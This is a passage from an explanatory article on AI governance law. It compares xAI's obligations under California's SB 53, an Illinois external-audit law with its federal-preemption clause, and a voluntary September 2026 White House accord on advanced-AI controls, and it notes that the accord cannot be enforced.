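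xAI's trade-secret argument would be harder to make against Illinois's law. The auditor will see xAI's secrets, but xAI can require the auditor to review them on site, take no copies and keep them confidential. xAI can also redact the published report. In its December framework, xAI said it complied with SB 53, which suggests it didn't then regard that law as a threat to its secrets.

### The White House accord

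On 29 September 2026, xAI and five other technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on how they govern their most advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to hire outside assessors.

The accord is voluntary, however, and no statute enforces it, so no regulator could fine a company solely for breaking its promise to appoint an auditor. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because the state's clause on federal rules accepts only a law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's.

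xAI could make its promise enforceable by writing it into its framework. If it committed there to an annual outside audit and then skipped it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. The June framework, which took effect three months before the accord, contains no such commitment.
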